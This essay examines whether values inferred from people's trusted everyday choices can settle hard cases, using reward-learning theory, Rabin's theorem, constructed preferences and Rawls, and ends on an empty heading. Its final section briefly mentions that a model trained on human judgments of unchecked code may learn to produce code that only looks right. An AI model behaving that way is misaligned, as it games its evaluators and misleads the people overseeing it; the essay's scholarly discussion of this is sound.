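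A trusted set should reduce the model's error on the choices the learner observes, because people follow the formula more closely there. It offers less protection when the learner applies the inferred reward somewhere else. Hong and Bhatia give no limit on how badly a machine could perform in a new environment, because some environments magnify even small differences between the inferred reward and the true one. If a learner infers the worker's values from canteen choices and applies them to the pension, there is no guarantee that the pension isn't one of those environments.

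## Why trusted choices leave hard cases undetermined

Suppose that the office worker is near-rational in some set of everyday choices, that the learner has identified that set correctly, and that the same values apply to hard cases (premises 1 to 3). Premise 4 requires the trusted choices, together with a stated rule for extending them, to determine what those values imply in hard cases. The choices alone cannot do this, however many the learner observes.

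### What five free hours are worth

The worker commutes by train and often chooses between a slow train and a faster, more expensive one. The faster trains save up to 30 minutes each way, and the worker takes one whenever the extra fare is less than 20 cents per minute saved. For example, the worker will pay $1.80 to save 10 minutes, but not $2.20. These choices are simple, low-stakes and familiar, and we can assume the worker always gets them right.

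At least two values explain the worker's choices. Under value A, every extra minute of free time is worth 20 cents. Under value B, the first 60 extra minutes in a day are worth 20 cents each and the rest are worth nothing. Taking a fast train in both directions gains the worker at most 60 minutes a day, so A and B imply the same choice on every trip.

Then the firm reorganises the worker's job so that it takes five hours less each day for the same pay. The worker can keep the free time or spend it on extra work for $30 a day, and chooses the work. Under value A, those 300 minutes are worth $60, so the choice is a mistake that costs the worker $30 a day. Under value B, they are worth only $12, so the choice leaves the worker $18 a day better off.

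The learner can't tell from the worker's decision which value is right, because the decision lies outside the trusted set. If A is right, the worker's planner makes mistakes in large decisions, perhaps because a cash offer is more vivid than free time. If B is right, the planner works well here too. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity therefore returns, even though the learner interprets every trusted choice correctly.

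Observing more train journeys would not help, and observing larger savings of time would help only up to a point. If the worker also paid 20 cents a minute to save two hours a day, the learner could rule out B, but a value like B that levels off at 121 minutes would still fit. The five hours are worth exactly $30 when the limit is 150 minutes, so the worker has made a mistake only if the limit is higher. The value of time also might not level off at all. If long stretches of free time let the worker do things that short ones don't, each minute after the first hour might be worth 40 cents, and the five hours would be worth $108.

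### Values reversed outside the trusted set

Values that fit every trusted choice can even have opposite signs in hard cases, as with the planner that chose the best lunch and the worst pension fund. The same construction works for any planner p and reward R that together reproduce everything a person does. We can define a new reward that equals R in the trusted set and −R in hard cases, and a new planner that works like p in the trusted set but, in hard cases, flips the sign of the reward before doing what p would do. The two sign changes cancel, so the new pair produces the same behaviour as the old one and satisfies premise 1 equally well.

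Requiring reward to depend on what the person gets in the same way in every decision rules out such reversals for money, because money is at stake both at the ticket counter and in the firm's offer. But no trusted choice involves more than an hour of extra free time, so the requirement still allows a value C, under which the first 60 minutes are worth 20 cents each and every later minute is worth −20 cents, perhaps because the worker gets lonely at home. Under C, the five hours are worth −$36, so the worker would pay to avoid them.

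Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a related result about someone who plans perfectly. The learner observes which situations this person enters and what they do there. If the person could reach a situation but never enters it, the reward there can take any value that would not make entering worthwhile, since a perfect planner would have entered if it were. If the person had no way of reaching the situation, the reward there can take any value at all. For example, if a worker could have taken unpaid leave and never did, the learner can infer that the leave was not worth the lost pay to them. But five free hours a day on full pay were never available before, so the worker's earlier choices put no limit on how much those hours would be worth to them.

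### Rabin's theorem

The train example is invented, but economists have found the same difficulty in a choice many people would make, which is to refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. The bet is easy to understand, and for many people the stakes are modest. In 2000 Matthew Rabin proved a theorem about what such refusals imply for larger bets under the standard economic rule. This rule says that a person maximises the average value of a function U, which measures how good each level of total wealth is. U is also *concave*, meaning that each extra dollar is worth no more than the last.

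Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, give a simple derivation. If the person refuses the bet at wealth w, the possible gain adds no more to U than the possible loss takes away:

U(w + 110) − U(w) ≤ U(w) − U(w − 100)

Let U′(w) be *marginal utility*, the value of one more dollar at wealth w. Because U is concave, each of the 110 dollars gained is worth at least U′(w + 110), and each of the 100 dollars lost is worth at most U′(w − 100). Therefore

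110 U′(w + 110) ≤ 100 U′(w − 100)

The two levels of wealth in this inequality are $210 apart, so marginal utility falls by at least one eleventh over that distance. If the person would refuse the bet at every level of wealth, marginal utility falls by at least another eleventh over each further $210. After 100 such falls, when the person is $21,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than a hundredth of a cent is worth now.

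This puts a ceiling on how good any prize can be. Measure U in units of one dollar at the person's current wealth. The first $210 of a prize adds at most 210 units, and each further $210 adds at most ten elevenths as much as the one before. Even an infinite prize adds no more than

210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 210 × 11 = 2,310

Losses grow in the same ratio. The first $210 lost costs at least 210 units, and each further $210 costs at least 1.1 times as much as the one before. A loss of $1,680, which is eight times $210, therefore costs at least

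210 × (1 + 1.1 + … + 1.1⁷) ≈ 2,402

No prize could make up for this. The person must therefore refuse a bet with an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning a billion dollars, though almost anyone who could afford the loss would accept it.

Unlike in the train example, the learner has a stated rule that gives a definite answer about the large bet, but the answer is absurd. More ordinary forms of U avoid this answer only by failing to explain why the person refused the small bet. If U is the logarithm of wealth, for example, the person refuses the $100 bet only if they own less than about $1,100.

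### Replies to Rabin

Cox and Sadiraj argue that the theorem counts against only one version of the rule, in which people care about their total wealth. People might instead care about what they gain or lose in each bet. In one of their examples, a gain of y dollars is worth about y to the power 0.9, and each dollar lost subtracts 0.9. Whatever their wealth, this person won't risk $100 on an even bet unless they could win at least about $149, so they refuse the bet that offers $110. But they will risk $1,680 on an even bet to win $3,412, which is not at all absurd.

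Both rules explain the small refusal, but one implies accepting an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning $10,000, and the other implies rejecting it. A learner that adopts Cox and Sadiraj's version also has to decide what counts as a gain or a loss in a pension. A fund that has fallen from $110,000 to $105,000 since last month may still have gained since the worker joined. The answer could depend on how the pension company frames the figures.

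Rabin thought that loss aversion explained refusals of small gambles better than any concave function of wealth. Cox and Sadiraj reply that loss aversion would not remove the difficulty in general, because another pattern of such refusals, involving only gains, leads to similarly absurd conclusions, including under prospect theory. They leave open whether people really choose that way.

The theorem assumes that a person would refuse the bet at every level of wealth, which nobody has observed. A single refusal implies only that the value of an extra dollar falls by one eleventh, so the premise itself extends a trusted choice to situations the learner has not seen. But a much weaker premise can still cause trouble. Refusing the bet across a wealth range of about $5,000 would imply that the value of an extra dollar falls by almost nine tenths over that range.

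One can also keep the standard rule and reject the small choices as a guide. On this view, the rule describes how people ought to choose, and anyone with moderate wealth should judge a $100 bet almost entirely by its average payout. Refusing it is then a mistake, even though the bet is simple and the person understands it. The learner should remove such refusals from the trusted set, which means premise 1 was false for some of the choices it relied on.

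This reply rejects the small choice because of what that choice implies about a large one, so it relies on people already seeing that refusing the billion-dollar bet would be foolish. A learner that trusted only low-stakes choices would have ignored that judgment, because it concerns very high stakes. The judgment seems reliable because the comparison is so lopsided, which suggests that a learner should use some high-stakes judgments to check its rule for generalizing from the trusted choices.

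### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke described the general form of this problem in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. In his example, someone who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. But perhaps by "plus" they have always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All their earlier sums fit both meanings, and by "quus" the answer should be 5. An instruction such as "carry on in the same way" does not help, because "the same way" can also be interpreted in more than one way.

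Value B resembles quus in that it matches a simpler rule up to a limit and departs from it afterwards. But while hardly anyone would seriously suspect a person of meaning quus, plenty of people would get little benefit from a fifth free hour. A learner therefore can't dismiss B as a philosopher's invention. (Kripke's sceptic also denies that there is any fact about what the person meant, and there may likewise be no fact about what the hours are worth to the worker.)

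### When a learned reward transfers

A learner most needs to know someone's values in hard cases, because it has no similar cases to copy. Rawat and Rust make the same point about economic policies with no close precedent, such as a cut in Denmark's car tax.

Computer scientists study a precise version of this step, in which a learner infers a reward in one *environment* and then uses it in a different one. An environment consists of situations, actions and the way actions lead from one situation to another. The theorems below assume unlimited data and a correct model of the planner, so any failure comes from the step itself.

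*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the standard models offer no guarantee even when the new environment is almost the same as the old one, because some of the rewards that fit the observed behaviour will be as far apart as two rewards can be in the new one. The paper illustrates this with an agent on a slippery grid, where trying to step right moves the agent straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability.

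Suppose one reward gives 1 point for any move to the right and −1 for any move to the left. A second reward gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On the slippery grid, trying to step right earns 1 point on average under both rewards, since the second averages (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1. The agent therefore behaves identically under both. On a dry grid, where every step goes where the agent intends, it should go right under the first reward and left under the second.

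A change in patience can cause a similar problem. Suppose the worker values next year's rewards at 90 percent of this year's. A learner could add 900 units to the reward for joining a savings plan and subtract 1,000 units for leaving it a year later. The worker counts that later penalty as 900 units today, so the changes cancel and the worker's choices stay the same. For someone who values next year's rewards at 95 percent, the penalty counts as 950 units, and the plan becomes 50 units less attractive. The distortion grows with the added amounts, which have no upper limit. This matters if the worker discounts future health when choosing lunch more steeply than an adviser should discount retirement income.

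Skalse and colleagues show that the learned reward can be almost arbitrary wherever the two environments respond differently to the same actions. They note that this result requires a reward that can vary with where an action leads, as it does on the grid. Stricter assumptions about the reward give better results. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lets the learned reward depend only on the current situation. According to *f-IRL* (2020), which builds on this work, a learner can then recover the true reward up to a constant and use it in the new environment regardless of how actions work there. This requires that the true reward also depend only on the current situation and that the old environment meet a technical condition.

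For the worker, this would mean that an hour at home is equally good whether it came from taking a fast train or from giving up extra work. That may be reasonable, but it is another assumption about which features of an option matter to the person.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that watching a person in two environments is enough for a learner to act well in a third if and only if watching the person there too would add nothing to what the learner already knows about the reward. Otherwise, some reward that fits the person's behaviour in both original environments leads to worse behaviour in the third.

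This condition can hold even when the learner never identifies the reward. In one simulation, wind pushed an agent around a grid. The agent's actions didn't affect the wind, so its behaviour couldn't show whether it preferred a north wind to a south wind. But the learner didn't need this information to choose the agent's moves. After observing experts under four patterns of wind, it could find the best behaviour for any other pattern.

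These results are encouraging for a learner that sees people in varied circumstances, but they don't cover the worker's five hours. Rolland and colleagues assume that all the environments contain the same situations and actions, and that the learner sees how an expert behaves in each situation. The train journeys never give the worker five extra free hours. Skalse and colleagues note that when two environments let people reach very different situations, the learned reward will mostly reflect the algorithm's built-in tendencies.

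A learner could instead gather evidence as it meets new tasks. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, 2017) divides the reward into a goal specific to each task and a part that stays the same across tasks, which covers matters such as health, money and moral principles. The learner proposes a plan for each new task, and if the plan is worse than the person's own, the person shows it the best one. The aim is to need as few of these corrections as possible. The learner has to extrapolate less, but it needs someone who knows the best plan for each new task, and in a hard case it has no reason to assume that the person does.

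### Preferring simple values

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) report in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that when many rewards fit the data, most existing methods pick one arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* warns that the result can depend on how the software breaks ties.

Choosing the simplest value that fits would be more principled. Simplicity could not solve the original problem because the learner was free to change the planner along with the reward, and the degenerate decompositions were then about as simple as the sensible one. Once the planner is fixed, the learner only compares rewards. Value A needs one number, the price of a minute. Value B also needs a limit, and C needs a limit and a second price. A learner that prefers simplicity therefore selects A. It also rules out most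 sign reversals, because each one needs an extra boundary.

However, premise 1 fixes the planner only in the trusted set. If the learner also has to explain why the worker took the extra work, it must account for a mistake under value A but not under value B, so B with a planner that always works well may be the simpler explanation overall. The learner can avoid this by ignoring what people do in hard cases, and it will then choose A. It could instead assume that people are near-rational in hard cases too, so that the worker's decision rules out A, but then it would not need a trusted set.

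The simplest value may also be wrong. Many good things become less valuable as people get more of them, so a value per unit that never falls is not especially plausible. Simplicity hardly settles how to value money, because a linear reward and a logarithmic one are both very short to write down but give an uncertain pension different values. Preferring simplicity works well for ruling out contrived values but helps less in choosing between ordinary ones.

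### Inferring values from other values

In the train example, the value of a long stretch of free time is a separate quantity that the learner can discover only from choices about long stretches. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx argued in 2025 that values can be inferred from other values. If he is right, trusted choices may reveal more about hard cases than that example suggests.

The worker presumably wants free time for some purpose. If other everyday choices show that the worker likes to spend an hour cooking and eating with the family and has few other uses for an evening, that would support a value like B. If the worker keeps turning down invitations to work on a novel, the learner has reason to prefer A, or a value under which long stretches are worth even more. A value that changed sign just beyond the trusted set would be hard to reconcile with either purpose.

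This kind of knowledge can help when it concerns *features*, the characteristics of an option that a person cares about. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm deciding how much to invest. A learner that observed the firm in two environments could not identify its reward. But once the learner knew that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, it could recover all three weights exactly.

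*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives an example in which a learner knows that Alice judges stories by four features. Her evaluations of four stories are enough for the learner to work out the weight she gives each feature: 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness, −1 for moral lessons and −2 for breaking rules. The learner can then use the features of any other story to predict how much she would like it.

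Both examples supply the stated rule that premise 4 requires, because someone has told the learner which features matter and that their contributions add up. But in a weighted sum, each additional unit of a feature is worth as much as the last. If the feature is minutes of free time, this assumption is value A. Describing the worker's purposes instead of the minutes helps, but the learner must still know how the worth of a family dinner changes as it gets longer, or whether a fourth hour of writing is as good as the first. De Font-Reaulx's argument gives a learner a reason to look for such connections between values, but trusted choices may not reveal all of them.

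### Acting only where the values agree

A learner could also keep every value that fits and act only when they all lead to the same choice. Skalse and colleagues point out that a learner often doesn't need to identify the reward, because all the plausible rewards may lead to the same outcome. Under both A and B, the worker should accept an offer of $70 a day for the extra work and refuse an offer of $10, so the learner can give good advice in either case without knowing which value is right.

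The drawback is that this approach gives no advice about offers between $12 and $60, including the $30 that the worker actually received. Bernheim and Rangel's rule for ranking options had the same drawback when trusted choices disagreed. The range also grows as the learner allows for more possible values. If minutes after the first hour might be worth 40 cents each, the upper end rises to $108. If C is possible, the learner can't even advise the worker to keep the hours when the firm offers nothing for them. If the hours could be worth any amount, the learner can't give advice about any offer.

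Saying nothing doesn't protect the worker either, because the worker still has to answer the firm, and whatever bias made the decision hard to trust may influence that answer.

Lazzati and Metelli propose a rule that always gives an answer. For each option, the learner finds the largest loss the person could suffer under any value that fits, compared with the best option under that value. It then chooses the option with the smallest such loss. The table shows the rule applied to the offer of $30 a day.

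| Value | Worth of the five hours | Loss from taking the work | Loss from keeping the hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 | $30 | $0 |
| B | $12 | $0 | $18 |
| C | −$36 | $0 | $66 |

If only A and B are possible, the worker should keep the hours, because that can lose at most $18 a day, while taking the work could cost $30. Lazzati and Metelli accept that even the smallest worst-case loss may be too large for some purposes, and that the learner must then collect more evidence or settle for a weaker guarantee.

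The recommendation also depends on which values the learner considers. If C is possible too, keeping the hours could cost $66 a day, so the worker should take the work. The learner has to decide whether to include C without help from the train journeys, because C fits them as well as A and B do.

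## Whether people already have values for unfamiliar cases

The train journeys could not show what five free hours a day are worth to the office worker, who may never have formed a view of their value, having never had so much free time. Premise 3 assumes that the values behind trusted choices also apply to hard cases. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) similarly treats values as psychological facts that cover even things that have never happened, such as the use of a new technology. But psychologists have found that people often work out what they prefer only when asked.

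### Preferences formed on request

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review of this research, uses a joke about three baseball umpires to illustrate three views of values. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, and people might likewise have values that they report with some error, as they would a body temperature. The second calls pitches as they are, and people might know their values by heart, like a multiplication table. The third says pitches are nothing until he calls them, and values might not exist until someone has to state them. Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the third view.

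Much of it comes from experiments he ran with Sarah Lichtenstein, including one on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers chose between two bets, using 25-cent chips. The safer bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The long shot had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Both bets gain nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when they later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87 percent of those who had chosen the safer bet asked more for the long shot.

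Someone who sticks to such answers can lose money without gambling. Suppose a person prefers the safer bet but values it at 8 chips and the long shot at 12. They buy the long shot for 12 chips, swap it for the safer bet and sell that for 8, ending up with no bet and 4 fewer chips. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that some people made these trades repeatedly.

The usual explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the chances of winning. The same reversal occurs without risk. In a study by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 74 percent of people chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years, but 75 percent put a higher cash value on the $2,500. A learner would infer from these people's choices that they are impatient and from the prices they named that they are patient, and both inferences would be wrong if the people had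 no settled view about waiting.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these findings as applied to economics. They tested 13 possible objections, including that participants behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers did eliminate them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. That is encouraging for a learner that trusts practised choices, but people can't repeat a decision such as when to retire until their answers are consistent.

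Slovic applies the theory to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, homes and surgery. Most choices of lunch in a canteen are not like this, although the anchoring experiments suggest that people partly make up the dollar values of everyday goods too. The theory creates a problem for the trusted-set approach because it gives a good reason to distrust hard choices but also suggests that no hidden preference lies behind them for a learner to recover.

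Bernheim holds a milder version of this view. He thinks people probably combine the many aspects of their experience into an overall judgment only when they have to choose or answer a question. On this account, the worker might arrive at a meeting about pensions liking restaurant meals, fearing poverty and wanting to help the children, but without having decided how much each concern matters relative to the others. The worker's lunch choices can reveal some of these concerns. The worker weighs them against each other only during the meeting, and may weigh them differently if the adviser brings up the children first.

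*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes constructed preferences from *non-attitudes*, which are answers from people who have no view at all. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse found that on several political issues, many people who answered the same question months apart gave almost random answers. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference at least shows something about a person's values, because it shows which considerations matter to them. Averaging many people's answers doesn't reliably cancel out the effects of either. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from data on whether AI prompts were harmful, the majority verdict changed for 18.6 percent of the prompts.

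### The dispute over the inner rational agent

In 2016 the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised the way behavioural economists talk about mistakes. An analyst who blames a wrong choice on inattention or weak self-control assumes that the person would otherwise have chosen rightly. The analyst pictures each person as an *inner rational agent* with consistent preferences, who deals with the world through an error-prone psychological shell. Correcting for the errors is then supposed to reveal those preferences.

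Sugden restated the objection in 2021 in a reply to critics of his book *The Community of Advantage*. He complains that nobody has described how this inner agent reasons. Psychologists can explain why a customer takes soup when soup comes first in the line and salad when salad does, without having to judge which choice was correct. If people's preferences depend entirely on context, removing its influence leaves no preference. Cass Sunstein replied, in Sugden's paraphrase, that people are obviously making errors and that the cases are too important to wait for a definition of error.

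Bernheim replies that his method needs no inner agent, because it sets choices aside only for errors of fact or logic. Sugden accepts this for Norma, who misremembered what was in the yellow box, but not for people who misjudge compound interest. He argues that an investment's final payout and its rate of return are two ways of describing the same payments, and that neither is more correct. To claim that someone misvalued the investment when it was described by its interest rate, an analyst has to imagine that person working out the payout and then discounting it at their own personal rate, which few people without financial training do.

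Sugden is right that failing a test on compound interest does not show how a person reasoned. But someone who expects $19 and will receive $24 is mistaken about something they care about, however they arrived at $19. Bernheim's reply therefore works when an observer can identify a specific false belief.

It gives less support to premise 3. An adviser could correct everything the worker believes about pensions, and the worker would still have to weigh spending now against spending later. If Bernheim is right about when people combine their concerns, the worker has not yet combined these two. The philosopher Johanna Thoma suggests asking what the person would prefer if they were well informed and reasoned ideally from their present interests. Sugden answers that a person's sense of what matters can be as sensitive to passing cues as their choice of dessert, so the reasoning may have no fixed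 starting point.

He also points out that some advice does not require one. A financial adviser can tell a 30-year-old that, other things being equal, a larger pension is better than a smaller one, without knowing whether they will spend it at 80 on a cruise, a care home or a charity. A learner could therefore safely recommend the cheaper of two otherwise identical funds. It could not work out how many restaurant meals the 30-year-old should give up now to pay for a larger pension, because they have not yet weighed one against the other.

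### Rawls's considered judgments

Moral philosophers have long tried to reason from easy cases to hard ones. The closest precedent for the trusted set is John Rawls's 1951 paper *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. Rawls proposed starting from the judgments of competent people and looking for principles that would account for those judgments. He set conditions on who was judging, how they judged, and what they judged.

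A competent judge has normal intelligence, knows what a reasonable person would know about the world, is willing to hear reasons on both sides and examine their own prejudices, and can imagine what other people's interests are like for them. The judge must not stand to gain from the verdict or fear punishment for it, and must have looked into the facts. The judgment should feel certain to the judge and agree with what other competent judges say about similar cases. It should not come from deliberately applying a principle, because the principle would then be tested against its own results. The cases should be real conflicts of interest of a kind that comes up in ordinary life, and preferably not especially difficult, so that people know the problems they are judging and have had a chance to think about them.

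Rawls asked for simple, familiar cases, but he did not require low stakes. His judge has nothing personal to lose, but the case can still matter a great deal to the people involved, as in a dispute over who should raise a child.

The next step is to find principles that would lead anyone who applied them carefully to the same verdicts, and then to apply them to cases that people find difficult or disagree about. Rawls treated the results as a test of the principles. A principle gains support if competent people, after thinking it over, accept what it implies. It can even override some of the original judgments if people come to feel that those judgments were mistaken.

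Rawls later developed this into the method of *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person adjusts principles and judgments to each other until they agree. In the 1971 version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes, even firm convictions are only "provisional fixed points". When a principle applies to a question on which the person has no view, they form a new judgment, which may agree or disagree with the principle. This differs from computing the value of a pension from choices about lunch, as a learner does, because the person has to look at the answer and decide whether to accept it.

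Rawls also proposed discarding judgments that people make hesitantly. One objection is that someone with far-right commitments may also feel some pull towards equality but be unsure about it. Discarding their hesitant judgments would remove the part of their outlook that reflection might have strengthened. A learner that keeps only confident choices could make the same mistake.

### When a hard case corrects an easy one

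Suppose a hospital doctor has for years routinely told patients with incurable cancer that they have a minor illness. The doctor wants to spare them distress, gains nothing by it and feels sure it is right, as do the other doctors on the ward. Then a patient mentions that she plans to visit her estranged son next summer. She will probably be dead by then, and she would go now if she knew. The case is unusual and upsetting, but the doctor sees that hiding the diagnosis would take away a decision that is hers to make.

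The same reason applies to the earlier patients. They also had people to see, wills to write and treatments to accept or refuse, and nobody had asked them about it. The doctor concludes that the routine lies were wrong too.

A learner that trusted only the routine judgments would have inferred that the doctor puts patients' comfort above telling them the truth, and would have advised another lie. Distress at one patient's story can also mislead people, so a judgment about a hard case should not automatically override the routine ones. Here the new judgment should take precedence because the doctor can name a fact they overlooked in the routine cases, and a reason they already accept elsewhere, for instance when asking patients' permission to operate.

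*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes changes of this kind, which come from learning, from changes of value that do not. If the doctor learned something about values they already held, a learner could have found those values, and premise 1 was false of the routine judgments. But people's preferences also drift, and people sometimes change them deliberately. In those cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, and the learner has no obvious reason to favour either.

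### Concepts that agree only in ordinary life

Two qualities can be closely correlated across a population even when the people who rank highest on one are not those who rank highest on the other. For example, tall men tend to be better at basketball, and the average player in the NBA, the American professional league, is about 6 feet 7 inches tall. Yet Lewis (2015) points out in *Why the tails come apart* that many thousands of American men are taller than that and do not play in the league. Skill also depends on things other than height. Because far more men are very tall than extremely tall, the best combination of height and everything else usually occurs among the very tall.

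In 2018 the blogger Scott Alexander extended the point to the meanings of words. Scandinavian countries come out happiest when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries do when surveys ask how much positive emotion people feel. A child who learns the word "happy" from the examples of a rich man with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain doesn't need to know which measure the word refers to, because both give the same answer in these cases.

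Suppose one country scores 9 for life ratings and 6 for emotion, another scores 6 and 9, and a third scores 3 on both. Someone who gives life ratings 70 percent of the weight puts the first country ahead of the second by 8.1 to 6.9, and someone who gives emotion 70 percent reverses the order. They agree that the third country is the least happy, and could agree about almost everyone they meet without noticing that they use the word "happy" differently. A person may not have settled on either weighting, because no ordinary case required one. If so, a learner could not find out which country this person considers happier by gathering more evidence of how they use the word in ordinary life.

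Alexander's main concern was morality. Nearly every moral outlook forbids stealing from the poor. But if all that matters is pleasure, a sufficiently powerful civilisation should perhaps fill the universe with blissful brain tissue, which many religious people would find abhorrent, not merely second best. He therefore doubted that the comparison with physical traits went far enough. People with an exceptionally strong grip usually have strong arms too, so choosing people by one measure still selects those who do well on the other, but the extreme recommendations of two moral outlooks may have nothing in common.

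The worker's pension is far from these extremes. It will mostly pay for food, rent and outings, which the worker already buys. Premise 3 is much safer to assume here than for a decision such as whether to live for a thousand years.

### Values outside their usual range

Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, has suggested that people's values may stop working in sufficiently strange situations. He compares this to machine learning, where programs often fail on examples unlike those they learned from. If every wolf in a set of photographs stands on snow and every fox on grass, a program can learn to distinguish white backgrounds from green ones, and then mistake a fox in the snow for a wolf. *Human safety problem*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, quotes a description of a person as a badly designed AI that is safe only in the sense that it has passed tests on "a very narrow distribution of inputs". Dai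 worries that even a well-meaning AI could give people so much power, or change their circumstances so quickly, that their moral development could not keep up.

This is worse than having to construct a preference, because someone who constructs one is still weighing things they care about, while on Dai's view the answer in a strange situation might be close to random. But the worry is hard to test. The program's label for the fox in the snow can be checked against what the animal is, but people's values can't be checked against anything outside their own judgments unless there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If people in some future society approve of something that horrifies us, their values may have malfunctioned or merely changed, and we can't call it a malfunction without making a normative assumption.

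### Extending a concept

Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the impossibility result about planners and rewards, has worked on how to carry values into new situations. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short introduction he co-wrote, uses the concept of death as its main example. Before the twentieth century, death meant that the heart had stopped. A person whose heart stopped also became permanently unresponsive, and their brain began to decay, so it made no difference which of these the definition mentioned. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police robot using the old definition would arrest heart surgeons for killing patients who went on to recover. Doctors and lawmakers moved to a definition based on the brain, which kept most of what people had meant by death.

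*Concept extrapolation* means extending a concept to unfamiliar cases while preserving as much of its old meaning as possible. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests ways to do this for values. One is to ask why the old feature mattered. People value happiness as an inner state, so if smiles no longer match feelings, the feelings matter. Another is to appeal to broader preferences about how to extend values, such as consistency, simplicity and respect for individuals.

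In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong said that sometimes there is one clear extension, sometimes there are several possible ones, and sometimes there is a mixture. His examples suggest that the extension is clear when the old features were all signs of one thing that people cared about, as a beating heart was a sign of a living person. It is unclear when people cared about several things for their own sake and had never had to choose between them. Armstrong's slides *"Generalised" models* mention a Croatian, communist Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. These loyalties were compatible until Yugoslavia broke up in 1991 and Croatia fought to leave it. The person might have felt all of them strongly, but that did not determine which should give way.

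*Reward splintering for AI design* offers a way to measure how much such ambiguity matters. Let f(r) be the weight the learner gives to each reward r that fits the evidence, with the weights adding up to 1, and let m(r) be the most that any course of action could achieve according to r. The measure is

Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r)

Suppose the worker's five free hours are equally likely to be worth $60 or $12, and the firm offers $30 for them. A learner that knew the true value would keep the hours if they were worth $60 and sell them for $30 if they were worth $12, getting $45 on average. A learner that has to act on the average value of $36 keeps the hours and gets $36 on average. The $9 difference is the cost of the ambiguity. If the firm offers $70, the worker should sell either way, so the measure is zero.

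Under the proposal, the learner asks people for guidance when the ambiguity has serious consequences. If their answers depend on how the question is put, the learner should adopt a cautious mixture of the possible extensions and accept that there is nothing more to learn. This fits the evidence on constructed preferences well. But a mixture works only when a compromise is workable, and the Yugoslav nationalist had no workable compromise between fighting for independence and not fighting for it.

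### How people settle new questions

People can still reason about situations that are new to them. Franklin and colleagues note that parliaments spend much of their time clarifying concepts when unforeseen situations arise. Judges do similar work when they decide whether an old law against opening other people's letters covers their emails. They ask what the law was for, conclude that it protected private communication, and usually find that it didn't matter that the letters were on paper. Most people would give the same answer, although few had a view about email before it existed. This fits De Font-Reaulx's argument that one can infer values from other values.

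People do not always agree, even about how to define death. New Jersey law, for example, lets people reject the brain-based definition on religious grounds. But when people with different starting views reach the same conclusion, a learner could often have predicted it. The argument may therefore need only a weaker version of Premise 3. The worker need not already have a value for five free hours, as long as the worker's underlying concerns are stable and good reflection on them would lead to much the same answer each time. A learner could test this by asking the question on different days and in different words. If the answers vary, it should treat the variation as a fact about the worker, not as random error in measuring a hidden value.

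A learner that takes part in this reflection also influences it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that if people form preferences while dealing with an AI system, high user satisfaction does not show whether the system respected their wishes or shaped them. Slovic and two colleagues recommended that survey designers openly accept this influence when they ask people to value unfamiliar things such as clean air. In their view, designers should work as architects who help to build a defensible answer, rather than archaeologists who dig for one. For the pension, that could mean showing the worker what each level of saving would buy, raising the worker's concerns in more than one order, and letting the worker weigh them. The result then depends on the worker's judgment in a decision that the learner had set aside as too hard for that judgment to be trusted.

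## Language models trained on judgments people can make reliably

Developers train language models more on people's judgments, such as which of two answers is better, than on their purchases. Many first fit a *reward model*, a program that predicts these judgments and can then score new answers without human input. Training on judgments works when people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Someone who asks for a healthy shopping list can check it, but hardly anyone could check a million lines of unfamiliar code. A model trained on people's judgments of such code may learn to write code that only looks right.

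One response is to train a model on answers that people can judge reliably and rely on it to generalise to the rest. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reward model that learns from requests such as one for a shopping list and must then judge proposals for advancing AI safety research. Premises 1 to 3 still apply, with judgments in place of choices, but this approach lacks the stated rule that premise 4 requires for extending judgments from the trusted cases to others. How the model generalises depends on its earlier training, and developers have to test it to find out.

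### Easy problems and hard ones

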